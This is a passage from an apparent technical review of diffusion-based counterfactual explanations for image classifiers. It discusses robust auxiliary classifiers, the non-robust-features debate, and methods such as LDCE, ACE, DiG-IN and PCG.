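| Exchanged auxiliary with the usual target | Which features depend on the choice of auxiliary? |
| Exchanged target with the usual auxiliary | Does the picture change when the classifier it is meant to explain changes? |

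The random target should resemble a real one as closely as possible. An untrained AlexNet may produce gradients with quite different textures from those of a trained ConvNeXt, and these could disturb the diffusion model to a different degree. A closer match would be the real target's gradient for an unrelated class, which would come from the same trained network but contain information about the wrong class. For example, ConvNeXt could push towards "pizza" while the auxiliary pushes towards "leopard".

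The auxiliary classifier supplies the whole step when it runs alone, but only a component of about half that length when it is combined with another network. At half strength, its gradient overcomes the pull towards the original image only where it exceeds 3 times its root-mean-square size, instead of 1.5 times, and far fewer pixel values are likely to reach that level. This may help to explain why the other classifiers recognised the intended class in 66% to 76% of the edits the auxiliary made alone but in only 14% to 23% of those it made with the random network. A fair comparison should therefore include a run with the auxiliary alone at half strength.

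A test that swaps one target classifier for another should include targets with known differences, such as one that relies on watermarks and one that does not. Otherwise, similar images could mean only that the targets have learned the same features. The test also needs several runs with different random noise to show how much edits vary when neither classifier changes. People should label at least a sample of the edits, because any classifier used for labeling may share weaknesses with the target or the auxiliary.

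None of the three groups ran all of these controls. Väth and colleagues used a random target, several real targets and the auxiliary alone, but only one auxiliary. Augustin and colleagues swapped the auxiliary but did not measure the differences, and Farid and colleagues compared only images made with and without the target. Computing time is not a serious obstacle. Väth and colleagues made 92,400 edits in about two days on four graphics processors, so at the same average speed, ten runs on 300 photographs would take less than two hours.

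## Can a readable image be faithful to a model that uses unreadable features?

A projected edit could misrepresent the target classifier even if a study ran all four controls and found that the auxiliary classifier adds almost nothing of its own to the edit. Cone projection suppresses patterns that people cannot see, and an ordinary classifier may use some of those patterns to tell real photographs apart. If it does, the edit leaves out part of what the classifier uses.

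The best-known evidence that such patterns are useful comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,$$

meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

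$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le r} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify normal photographs, yet a tiny change can make it point to the wrong class.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether ordinary classifiers can learn from such features alone:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the normal training pictures.
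2. Pick a new class for each picture, either at random or by taking the next class on the list, so that dogs become frogs and frogs become horses.
3. Change the picture by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance so that the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the changed picture with the new class.
5. Train a second network from scratch on these pictures only.

To a person, the new training set looks obviously mislabelled, with dogs labelled "frog", for example. But on unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures, the second network was right 63.3% of the time when the training labels were random classes and 43.7% when each label was the next class on the list. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

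A network that learned what the dogs in the next-class set look like would label real dogs as frogs and get almost every test picture wrong. The second network must therefore have learned from the faint changes, which can help it recognise real frogs only if pictures of real frogs contain similar patterns.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with a robust network. Changes this small seldom alter a robust network's predictions, so the resulting pictures should contain hardly any faint patterns of the new class. A network trained on these pictures predicted the correct class for only 5.8% of test pictures and the next class on the list for 65.5%, so this time it had learned from the visible content.

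Ilyas and colleagues also argue that explanations cannot be "both human-meaningful and faithful" as long as models rely on non-robust features. Methods that impose human expectations on an explanation hide features that help the model predict, so making explanations both readable and faithful requires changing how the model is trained. Cone projection, introduced three years later, leaves the model unchanged and imposes human expectations through a robust classifier's gradient.

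### The replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the experiment, three of which are relevant to this conclusion. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the faint changes contained weak traces of visible features. When the new classes are random, visible features start out unrelated to the labels, so even a slight push towards the new class makes them informative. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-class set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the test pictures. After training on the next-class set, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

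Visible traces therefore explain part of the random-class result but not the next-class result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to come from the nine-group version of ImageNet. The matching CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so visible traces may account for a larger share of the total than Goh's comparison implies.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unmodified. Wallace trained a network briefly, let it label the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures with their wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on information about the first network, which is a form of distillation.

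In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that features pass from one network to the other and say this was always their hypothesis. If the first network mistakes a horse on a green background for a frog, the second can learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true. Wallace's mechanism also requires labels that depend on how the first network classifies each picture. In the next-class set, a fixed rule chose the labels, so only the faint changes to the pictures could carry that information.

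The reply that matters most for visualization is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), in which Nakkiran made adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the correct one. These examples fooled the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network at most 1.7% of the time. Standard attacks of the same size fooled a new network 52.1% of the time when the change to each pixel was limited, and 82.5% when the Euclidean size of the whole change was limited.

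Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack. The table shows the results alongside those of Ilyas and colleagues. High accuracy on the correct labels means that the second network learned from the faint changes, and high accuracy on the shifted labels means that it learned from the visible content.

| Changes to the training pictures | Correct labels (%) | Shifted labels (%) |
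|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran, standard Euclidean attack | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, standard per-pixel attack | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran, special Euclidean attack | 2.8 | 70.8 |
| Nakkiran, special per-pixel attack | 2.5 | 75.9 |

An ordinary classifier's unreadable sensitivity thus has at least two sources: patterns in real images and accidents of one network's training. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to rule out the second.

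They also cite their own figures, 43.7% against 16.2%, as evidence that networks can prefer faint features to visible ones. This preference looks less general under Nakkiran's standard attacks. It almost disappeared with a larger Euclidean limit and reversed in favor of the visible content with a per-pixel limit.

The distinction matters because leaving out an accident harms an explanation much less than leaving out a real pattern. In the two-pixel example, the large weight on the pixel that never varies has no effect on decisions about natural images. A picture can omit that weight and still correctly describe how the classifier handles real photographs, but it can't do so if it omits a faint pattern that real frogs contain. Guidance follows the ordinary gradient, as standard attacks do, so it probably picks up both.

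### Are the faint patterns real features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the faint patterns are outside supervised learning (training on labelled examples). They built one set of pictures to contain only the features of a robust classifier and another to contain only those of an ordinary one. They trained networks on each set in several ways and measured how well a linear classifier could use what the networks had learned.

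The table gives their results for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Each result is a percentage of the accuracy that the same kind of training reaches on the original pictures. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture without using labels.

| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 88.0 | 64.5 |
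| Contrastive learning | 77.5 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion model | 86.1 | 14.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That may explain why people see only noise in these features, but it does not make a readable image more faithful to the model. ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer learned from labels, so these shortcuts were available to them. An explanation of either model has to describe the features it uses, rather than those a different kind of network would find useful.

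The cause of adversarial examples remains disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. It is also unclear how well people can recognize the patterns in these examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and, for most of the images, chose correctly more often than chance. The paper still treats non-robust features as useful for prediction but beyond human recognition, perhaps because our eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns spread over the whole image.

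### What the difference in accuracy shows

The accuracy gap between an ordinary classifier and a robust one gives a rough idea of what the ordinary one might gain from features the robust one ignores. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.3% accurate and their robust one 90.8%, a gap of 4.5 points with the same architecture and training pictures. On ImageNet, the gap in Väth and colleagues' study was much wider, with 57.9% for the robust ResNet-50 and 87.8% for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt is therefore right and the robust classifier wrong on at least 299 of every 1,000 photographs.

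Not all of this advantage comes from unreadable features. ConvNeXt is larger and was trained on more data, which may make it better at visible details, such as the differences between dog breeds. Still, the gap shows that a robust auxiliary is a poor guide to many of the distinctions ConvNeXt makes.

A small gap would not prove that unreadable features are unimportant either, because visible and faint features often give the same answer. Ilyas and colleagues built two more CIFAR-10 training sets, one using a robust network and the other an ordinary one. For each set, they altered unrelated pictures until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the originals. Networks given ordinary training on these sets reached 85.4% and 87.7% accuracy, respectively. Under an attack of size 0.25, their accuracies were 48.2% and 0.8%, so they had learned quite different features. Training on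 either set was enough to classify most test pictures, and accuracy alone cannot show which kind of feature a network relies on when both are present.

### Is an adversarial example an explanation?

The conflict between readable and faithful images is related to an older dispute about counterfactual explanations. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a desired answer $y_{\text{des}}$, the same optimisation problem can produce either a counterfactual or an adversarial example:

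$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')+\lambda\,d'\big(f(x'),y_{\text{des}}\big).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new image is from the original, $d'$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are therefore formally equivalent. In their view, an explanation seems satisfying when people understand what the inputs mean, as they do with a salary but not with pixel values. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two coincide, and derive limits on how far their results can differ.

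Freiesleben (2020; published in *Minds and Machines* in 2022) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two are different. The paper's example is a hypothetical perfect classifier of handwritten digits. The smallest change to a 3 that makes the classifier answer 9 produces a real 9 that looks similar to the 3. This is a counterfactual explanation, but no adversarial example exists because the classifier is never wrong.

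Freiesleben defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples by different conditions. A counterfactual is the input closest to the original that gets a different answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An adversarial example only has to be close to the original, but the classifier must be wrong about it. A counterfactual becomes a counterfactual explanation only when someone presents it in a way that a person can understand.

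Requiring the closest alternative helps keep irrelevant changes from looking like causes. Suppose a bank's system rejects a woman's loan application, and she learns that it would accept a man with a higher salary. If gender has no effect on the system, it would also accept a woman with that salary. Showing her this closer alternative would make clear that a higher salary was enough, while the more distant one makes gender look like a cause. Edited photographs can mislead in the same way. If a ladybug gains a weevil's snout and the leaf beneath it also changes colour, the viewer cannot tell whether the leaf affected the classification.

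By these definitions, a projected edit of an ordinary classifier's input is usually not a counterfactual, because an adversarial example lies much closer to the original photograph. The edit does fit Freiesleben's broader category of contrastive explanations, which includes any input that the classifier answers differently if people can understand the contrast with the original. Freiesleben doubts that a different measure of distance would solve the problem. Adversarial examples look almost identical to the originals, so any measure that matches human judgement should also count them as close.

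Freiesleben also has doubts about surrogate models, which stand in for the model under study. An attacker can use a surrogate because only the attack's success matters, but an explanation based on a surrogate that differs from the original model may mislead people about how the original works. Freiesleben did not discuss cone projection, but the same concern applies because cone projection's auxiliary classifier is partly a surrogate.

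Augustin and colleagues want explanations to be understandable first, and they say that noise patterns do not show whether a classifier has learned the right features. On this view, noise that changes a classifier's answer explains nothing to the person who sees it. But if an explanation must above all report what drives the decision, Ilyas and colleagues are right that a readable picture fails whenever unreadable features play a part.

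The first position is more convincing as a requirement for communication, and the second as a requirement for truth. A readable image can meet both if people treat it as a partial account of the features the model uses, so whether it is faithful depends on which claim they base on it. Leaving out a faint pattern is then acceptable, but presenting the visible feature as the only basis for the model's prediction is not.

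### Three claims about the same picture

For a hypothetical classifier that decides between "horse" and "zebra", adding stripes to a horse changes the picture by 20 in Euclidean distance and raises the zebra score by 2. Adding a certain faint pattern raises the score by the same amount but changes the picture by only 0.5. A readable edit shows the stripes and omits the pattern.

Adding the stripes raises the model's score, which anyone can check by running the classifier on the picture before and after the edit. Guided denoising also changes other things, so the check should isolate the stripes, for example by restoring the original pixels everywhere except on the animal or by adding similar stripes to other photographs. Ordinary classifiers seem to respond to readable features. In Väth and colleagues' experiments, ConvNeXt, an ordinary classifier, assigned most of the edits guided only by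 the robust classifier to the intended class.

The claim "This is what the model is most sensitive to" is false for the stripes. The score rises by 0.1 per unit of distance for the stripes and by 4 for the faint pattern, so the classifier is 40 times more sensitive to the pattern. The claim is also false for filtered images in general, because the unfiltered gradient is by definition the direction of greatest sensitivity. Real experiments show a similar gap in distances. Augustin and colleagues' edits for a robust ResNet-50 were on average 48 away from the original photographs, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used changes of at most 3 to switch an ordinary network's predicted class on the nine-group ImageNet. A readable picture can come close to supporting the claim only when a robust classifier supplies its own gradient.

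Whether the model recognises a class by a given feature depends on what real photographs contain. If real zebras differ from horses in both the stripes and the faint pattern, at the strengths given above, each accounts for half of the difference in score. If the pattern never occurs in photographs, the stripes account for all of the difference, even though the classifier is 40 times more sensitive to the pattern. Neither the gradient nor the edited picture shows which case holds. Finding out requires real photographs with and without the feature, or photographs from which it has been removed.

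When Augustin and colleagues edited images towards "bee", the edits added flowers and no bee. This shows that flowers raise the classifiers' scores for "bee". In the training photographs, they found that the flowers are often much larger than the bee, which explains how a classifier could have learned the association. The edits alone don't show whether a classifier recognises bees by the flowers. That would require testing it on flowers without bees and on bees away from flowers.

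### Does robust training favour misleading features?

The robust classifier may also rely on different visible features from the target classifier. In Augustin and colleagues' "Granny Smith" edits, text appeared for the robust ResNet-50 but not for the Swin Transformer or ConvNeXt. The two ordinary classifiers were trained on a larger dataset, which may explain the difference, but robust training could also have strengthened the link between apples and text.

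Adversarial training can reward a classifier for using a spurious feature when that feature is larger than the core feature, which is a real sign of the class. Suppose the core feature is always 1 for apples and −1 for other fruit. The spurious feature, a watermark, is 2 or −2 and agrees with the class in 95% of photographs. A classifier that uses only the core feature is always right on normal photographs, but it is always wrong under an attack that can shift a feature by 1.5, because the attack turns 1 into −0.5. A classifier that uses only the watermark is still right 95% of the time under the same attack, which reduces 2 only to 0.5.

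Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this effect in linear regression with separate core and spurious features. Adversarial training increased reliance on the spurious features when the attack was limited in Euclidean length or in the sum of its absolute changes. When the limit was on the change to each input value, reliance increased only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. The robust ResNet-50 that Augustin and colleagues used was trained against all three kinds of attack.

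*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) found that robust training can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. This can happen when the training attacks limit the change to each input value and the spurious features are correlated with the labels but do not dominate. It can happen even when the spurious correlation is extreme, if the core features are easy to learn. These results are for simple models, so they do not show whether robust training increased or reduced the ResNet-50's reliance on such features.

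Boreiko and colleagues' watermark test gives a more direct comparison. The watermark reduced the share of correct "Granny Smith" answers by a relative 28% for the robust ResNet-50 and 41% for the ordinary one. The ordinary network was affected at least as much, so robust training did not create the link between apples and watermarks. The missing text in the Swin Transformer's and ConvNeXt's edits is therefore weak evidence that those classifiers ignore watermarks.

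## Can the auxiliary robust classifier be replaced?

Since 2022, researchers have found several ways to make recognisable edits for an ordinary classifier without taking class features from a robust one. Some methods filter the target classifier's gradient or pass it through many denoising steps. Others adjust the inputs of a text-to-image model or restrict what an edit may change. Most of these methods add another source of class features, such as a diffusion model that knows the class by name or a real photograph of the class. Farid and colleagues object to cone projection because viewers cannot tell which features come from the target classifier, and that objection also applies to these new sources.

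### Filtering the target's gradient

Farid and colleagues designed Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (LDCE) to avoid this problem. It uses a latent diffusion model, in which an autoencoder compresses the picture into a small grid, called the latent, with a few numbers at each location. The diffusion model adds and removes noise in the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Compression alone does not stop adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues followed the target's gradient in the latent without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible edits.

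LDCE compares the target classifier's gradient with the gradient of an implicit classifier. The diffusion model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the name of the intended class and once without. The difference between the two predictions gives the conditional score minus the unconditional score. By Bayes' rule, this is the gradient of the class's log-probability according to the diffusion model.

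Let $v_i$ be the target's gradient at location $i$ of the latent and $w_i$ the implicit classifier's. The filter keeps or deletes each $v_i$ separately:

$$\tilde v_i=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if the angle between } v_i \text{ and } w_i \text{ is at most } \gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

LDCE then scales the remaining parts of the target classifier's gradient to a fixed length and adds them to the unconditional prediction, along with a term that pulls the image towards the original. It uses the implicit classifier's gradient only to select which parts of the target classifier's gradient to keep.

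The table shows results from the 2024 version of the paper by Farid and colleagues for an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. One version of LDCE uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with class labels, and the other uses Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model.

| Method | FID | Edits that change the answer as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels, no filter | 21.7 | 98.4 |
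| Class labels, with filter | 14.0 | 83.1 |
| Text, no filter | 38.0 | 98.5 |
| Text, with filter | 21.0 | 84.4 |
| DVCE | 15.1 | 99.6 |

The filter made the pictures more realistic without making the edits smaller. With class labels, the average Euclidean distance from the original was 41 without the filter and 42 with it. But about 15% more of the edits failed to change the target's output, so the filter also removed something the target responds to. That could be adversarial patterns, real features that the diffusion model does not associate with the class, or both.

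The figures for DVCE differ sharply from those in the 2023 preprint, which gave an FID of 23.9 and a success rate of 84.0%. According to the newer figures, DVCE almost always changes the target classifier's prediction, so discarding failed edits would remove very few.

LDCE needs no robust classifier, and its text version needs no training on the target's data. The text version was also faster than DVCE, taking 156 seconds for four edits on one graphics card, compared with 210 seconds for DVCE.

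Its edits have led to at least one finding about a target classifier that held up on other photographs. Farid and colleagues took photographs that the ResNet-50 had misclassified and edited them towards the correct class. A young bald eagle gained the white head and tail of an adult, a painted wooden spoon lost its paint, and a closed shoe became an open sandal. They then collected 50 photographs of each unusual kind from the internet, and the ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted spoons and 48% of the closed sandals. The edits helped the researchers decide what to look for, but a diffusion model that associates bald eagles with white heads could have produced a similar edit on its own, so the evidence about the ResNet-50 comes from the collected photographs.

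### How much passes the filter by chance

In the preprint, Farid and colleagues wrote that their filter "eliminates confounding elements, such as an auxiliary classifier". The 2024 version replaces "eliminates" with "substantially diminishes". The weaker wording is easier to defend, because the filter would keep part of even a gradient that had no information about the class.

The filter compares directions at one location at a time, and each location holds only a few numbers. Stable Diffusion's latent has four per location, the size that Luu and colleagues give for their own method, and the ImageNet model with class labels probably has three. In so few dimensions, unrelated directions are often close together. The probability that a random direction lies within an angle $\gamma$ of a given one is

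$$\frac{1-\cos\gamma}{2}\ \text{ in three dimensions and }\ \frac{\gamma-\sin\gamma\cos\gamma}{\pi}\ \text{ in four,}$$

with $\gamma$ in radians in the second formula. The table gives the result for the thresholds that Farid and colleagues used.

| Threshold | Where they used it | Passes by chance, three numbers (%) | Passes by chance, four numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | ImageNet with class labels; pets and flowers with text | 14.6 | 9.1 |
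| 50° | ImageNet with text | 17.9 | 12.1 |
| 55° | Faces, preprint | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| 90° | Faces, 2024 version | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The parts of the target's gradient that survive by chance all point roughly along the gradient of the diffusion model's implicit classifier, because the filter deletes the parts that don't. Suppose that the two gradients have the same length at every location and that the target's directions are random. At 45°, the surviving parts then have an average cosine of 0.85 with the implicit classifier's gradient in three dimensions and 0.83 in four. If the deleted locations are counted as zeros, the cosine between the whole filtered gradient and the whole implicit gradient is about 0.33 in three dimensions and 0.25 in four. For comparison, cone projection at 30° gives a cosine of 0.5 with the auxiliary's gradient when the target's and auxiliary's gradients are perpendicular.

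A random target would therefore take between half and two thirds as much from the implicit classifier at each step as cone projection takes from a robust one. Deleting most of the gradient does not weaken this effect, because LDCE scales the rest back up. In three dimensions, if the implicit direction stayed constant over 100 steps, the contributions along it would add up to $100\times0.33=33$. The remainder, which changes direction randomly at each step, would reach only about $\sqrt{100}\times0.94=9.4$. Over 90% of the squared change would then come from movement towards the class as the diffusion model has learned it.

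If this is right, LDCE might add class features even for an untrained target, as cone projection did in the random-network test. But this inference rests on simplified assumptions. A real network's gradient varies in length from place to place, neighbouring locations are related, and the implicit classifier's direction changes as the picture forms. Running LDCE with an untrained target and counting how often other classifiers recognise the intended class would test the inference directly, but neither version of the paper includes this test.

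Farid and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the target's signal, but they stress that, unlike DVCE's robust classifier, it cannot add features. This is true of a single location at a single step, where the filter either keeps the target's gradient or deletes it. Across the whole image, however, choosing which gradients to keep can create a pattern, just as erasing every tail from a series of coin tosses leaves only heads.

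They recommend making several edits with different random noise, since a feature suppressed in one may appear in another. This helps when the filter removes a feature only occasionally, but not when the diffusion model never associates the feature with the class, as with a hospital's logo on an X-ray, because the filter would then keep it only by chance.

### Taking the gradient through repeated denoising

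Two methods by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie use no class labels in the diffusion model. Because the classifier has trouble with noisy images, DiME (2022) runs the whole remaining denoising process at every step and computes the target's gradient on the clean result, whereas DVCE uses a one-step denoised estimate. The number of denoising operations in DiME grows with the square of the number of steps. With 100 steps, one edit takes $100+99+\dots+1=5{,}050$ operations.

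ACE (2023) runs an adversarial attack on a diffusion model and a classifier combined. It adds noise to the picture, denoises it, and gives the result to the classifier. The attack changes the picture until the classifier outputs the intended class. Because denoising destroys some faint patterns, the attack has to find changes that survive it. ACE then keeps only the regions that changed most and restores the original elsewhere. The computation required is proportional to the number of denoising steps multiplied by the number of attack steps. In the timing test by Farid and colleagues, one ACE edit took 184 seconds, more than three times as long as a DVCE edit.

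These methods bring in less outside influence than the others in this section. An unconditional diffusion model affects which changes look natural, but it has no information about the intended class. If the target classifier were untrained, the only source of class features would be the original photograph.

Changes that survive denoising can still be faint, though. On ImageNet, Farid and colleagues found that ACE left photographs almost untouched, which makes it hard to see what mattered to the classifier. For three pairs of similar animals, such as cheetah and cougar, ACE's two versions changed the ResNet-50's prediction in 47% to 97% of edits, compared with 88% to 100% for LDCE with class labels. ACE's edits also stayed closer to the originals, as measured by a similarity score. Farid and colleagues count this against ACE, although ACE's developers had introduced the score as a measure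 of closeness, with higher being better.

ACE's FID scores need care for a related reason, which is that ACE restores parts of the original photograph after editing it. On edits that add or remove a smile, this step lowered one version's FID from 26.1 to 3.2, while the success rate stayed at about 95%. Most of that improvement must come from the restored parts.

Both methods do better on faces, where the edits change a smile or apparent age. DiME changed the classifier's prediction in 97% of cases. Similarly, Vaeth and colleagues found that averaging an ordinary classifier's gradients worked when the classes were few and clearly different. Telling apart 1,000 ImageNet classes depends more on fine texture, which gives an ordinary classifier's gradient more faint patterns to exploit.

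### Optimising the inputs of the diffusion model

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, leave the denoising steps alone and change what goes into them. They use Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no new noise along the way, so the finished picture depends only on the starting noise $z_T$ and the text information at each step. That information consists of a prompt encoding $C_t$ and an encoding of the empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$. If $D$ is the decoder and $z_0$ the final latent, the method looks for

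$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\; -L\Big(D\big(z_0(z_T,(C_t),(\varnothing_t))\big)\Big),$$

where the loss $L$ can come from any differentiable classifier. Each update sends the gradient back through the decoder and every sampling step. The chain is too large to keep in memory, so the method recomputes intermediate results as it goes, which costs time.

Optimising the generator's inputs avoids adding adversarial gradients directly to the picture. Changes to the inputs affect the picture only through the generator, and Stable Diffusion seldom produces the fine noise that fools an ordinary classifier. It can still produce such noise, because the optimisation adjusts many numbers at every step.

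To make a counterfactual, the method first finds inputs that reproduce the original photograph. It then swaps the class name in the caption, for example changing "dog" to "cat" in the description of a dog on a beach. The picture therefore shows a cat before the target classifier is used. Optimisation then raises the target's probability for "cat" and reduces changes to the background.

In a user study on randomly selected images, participants compared DiG-IN's edits with DVCE's. They found 76.0% of DiG-IN's edits realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, and saw meaningful features of the new class in 81.3% of DiG-IN's edits, compared with 63.7% of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN's edit in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%.

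The study shows that DiG-IN makes better pictures, but not that they are better evidence about the target classifier, because the new class name in the caption can supply whiskers and ears by itself. Augustin and colleagues report that the target often assigns a low probability to pictures made by changing only the caption, so the optimisation does add something. The target's contribution is the difference between the pictures before and after optimisation, which a viewer cannot identify from the finished edit alone. Protecting the background also discourages the edit from adding watermarks or scenery that the target may rely on.

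The same framework can compare two classifiers, which partly avoids the problem. Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures that one classifier gave a high probability of belonging to a class and the other a low one. Because both classifiers score the same picture, the way the generator depicts the class cannot by itself explain why they disagree. For an adversarially trained vision transformer and an ordinary one, the search produced objects with clear shapes but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the ordinary network gave most of them a probability close to zero. This agrees with earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape, although a faint pattern could also have lowered the ordinary network's score.

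The search produced images of plain waffles that CLIP, used as an ImageNet classifier, labelled "waffle iron", and images of stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge". CLIP made the same errors on real photographs from the internet, and it mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

### Pictures of single units

DiG-IN can also maximise the activation of one unit in the network's last layer. The search needs a starting prompt, so a vision-language model first lists the objects in the training photographs that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion then generates images of each object, and the object whose images activate the unit most on average becomes the starting prompt.

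Augustin and colleagues show four units of one ImageNet network that all respond to some kind of water. Each unit's average activation was between 12.7 and 18.2 on the pictures made for it, and at most 2.7 on the pictures made for any of the other three. The method can thus separate units that a short description would not distinguish.

They also edited photographs to raise or lower two units in a ResNet-50 that earlier researchers had labelled as responding to irrelevant backgrounds. One unit responded to sand and affected the class "fiddler crab". In one photograph, removing the sand lowered the unit's activation from 2.24 to 0.02 and the probability of "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.04, although the crab hardly changed. Optimising the pixels directly had reached an activation of 9.76, but it produced artificial patterns and gave "fiddler crab" a probability of 0.00.

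This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the detailed examples cover only half a dozen units, all in the last layer, where units tend to respond to things that have names. Units in earlier layers often respond to textures or curves that are harder to describe in a prompt. The starting prompt is also biased towards whatever a language model can recognise in the training photographs, so the visualization of a unit that responds to a faint pattern in pictures of water might just show water.

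### Restricting where or what an edit may change

ECED (Luu et al., 2025) restricts the edit to one region. It computes a heat map of the areas that support the original class, marks the strongest as editable, and sets the target classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. It repeats a cycle of denoising, decoding and updating the latent until the target classifier predicts the intended class. Before this cycle, it must fine-tune the decoder for each photograph to keep the background the same.

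Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient still points less than 90° away from the full one, so a small step should still help. The proof is short because pruning only deletes entries. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ the pruned one,

$$\cos\angle(u,v)=\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}.$$

If the editable region holds 10% of the gradient's squared length, the cosine is 0.32 and the angle is about 72°. The method then needs more steps to get the same effect, as Luu and colleagues acknowledge.

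The restriction reduces changes to the background but does nothing to prevent adversarial patterns inside the editable region. Recognisable features can come from the diffusion model, because ECED gives it a text prompt naming the intended class at every denoising step. This influence is more direct than in LDCE, where the class name only affects which parts of the target's gradient are kept. ECED might well produce a convincing Persian cat even with an untrained target, since the prompt names that class. The heat map also has some influence, because an edit cannot reveal a feature outside the region the map selects.

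*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the kind of feature that may change. Its method attacks the target through a diffusion model, much as ACE does, but also penalises changes to spurious features, which correlate with a class but don't cause the label. To find these features, it trains a second network to split the target's internal representation into a causal part and a spurious part. It then trains another classifier on the spurious part and penalises edits that change this classifier's output. Each new target therefore requires labelled data and extra training.

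Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious features, and leave them out because changing them seldom gives useful advice. This may give tidier explanations, but it is a poor choice for finding a classifier's faults. If their method had worked perfectly on the "Granny Smith" photographs, it would have hidden the watermarks that pixel-space edits exposed. Separating causal from spurious features also introduces a new influence, since it assumes that the two parts are independent.

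### Using robust networks to measure distance

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* introduces a method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), that keeps a robust network but uses it to measure the distance between two images. Only the target classifier predicts the class. The robust network was trained on ImageNet, while the target classifiers classify animal faces, features of human faces, or healthy and diseased leaves. The robust network therefore has no output for "smiling" or "diseased leaf" that could guide the edit.

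PCG works with StyleGAN, an image generator $g$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture in one pass. It makes an edit in the following steps:

1. Find the list $z_0$ that reproduces the original photograph and the list $z_T$ that reproduces a real photograph of the intended class.
2. Place several points between them and adjust these points until the pictures change as gradually as possible according to the robust network.
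3. Release the endpoint $z_T$ and adjust the whole path, while also asking the target to assign the endpoint to the intended class.
4. At regular intervals, move the endpoint to the picture on the path that is closest to the original and that the target still assigns to the intended class.

If $h_k$ is the activation of the robust network's layer $k$ and $w_k$ a weight that corrects for the layer's size, the quantity to minimise in step 2 is

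$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|^2.$$

Step 3 adds the target's classification loss, with a weight that starts near zero and grows.

On animal faces, PCG had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four other methods that search StyleGAN's inputs. PCG's edits had a perceptual distance from the original of 0.24, compared with 0.59 for the closest alternative, and changed the target's prediction in 95% of cases. PCG's advantage was even larger on measures that use robust networks, but those scores are less convincing because robust networks resemble one another and PCG minimises a distance of the same kind. An edit takes about 3.4 minutes on a fast graphics processor, and training a generator for a new kind of image took about 140 hours.

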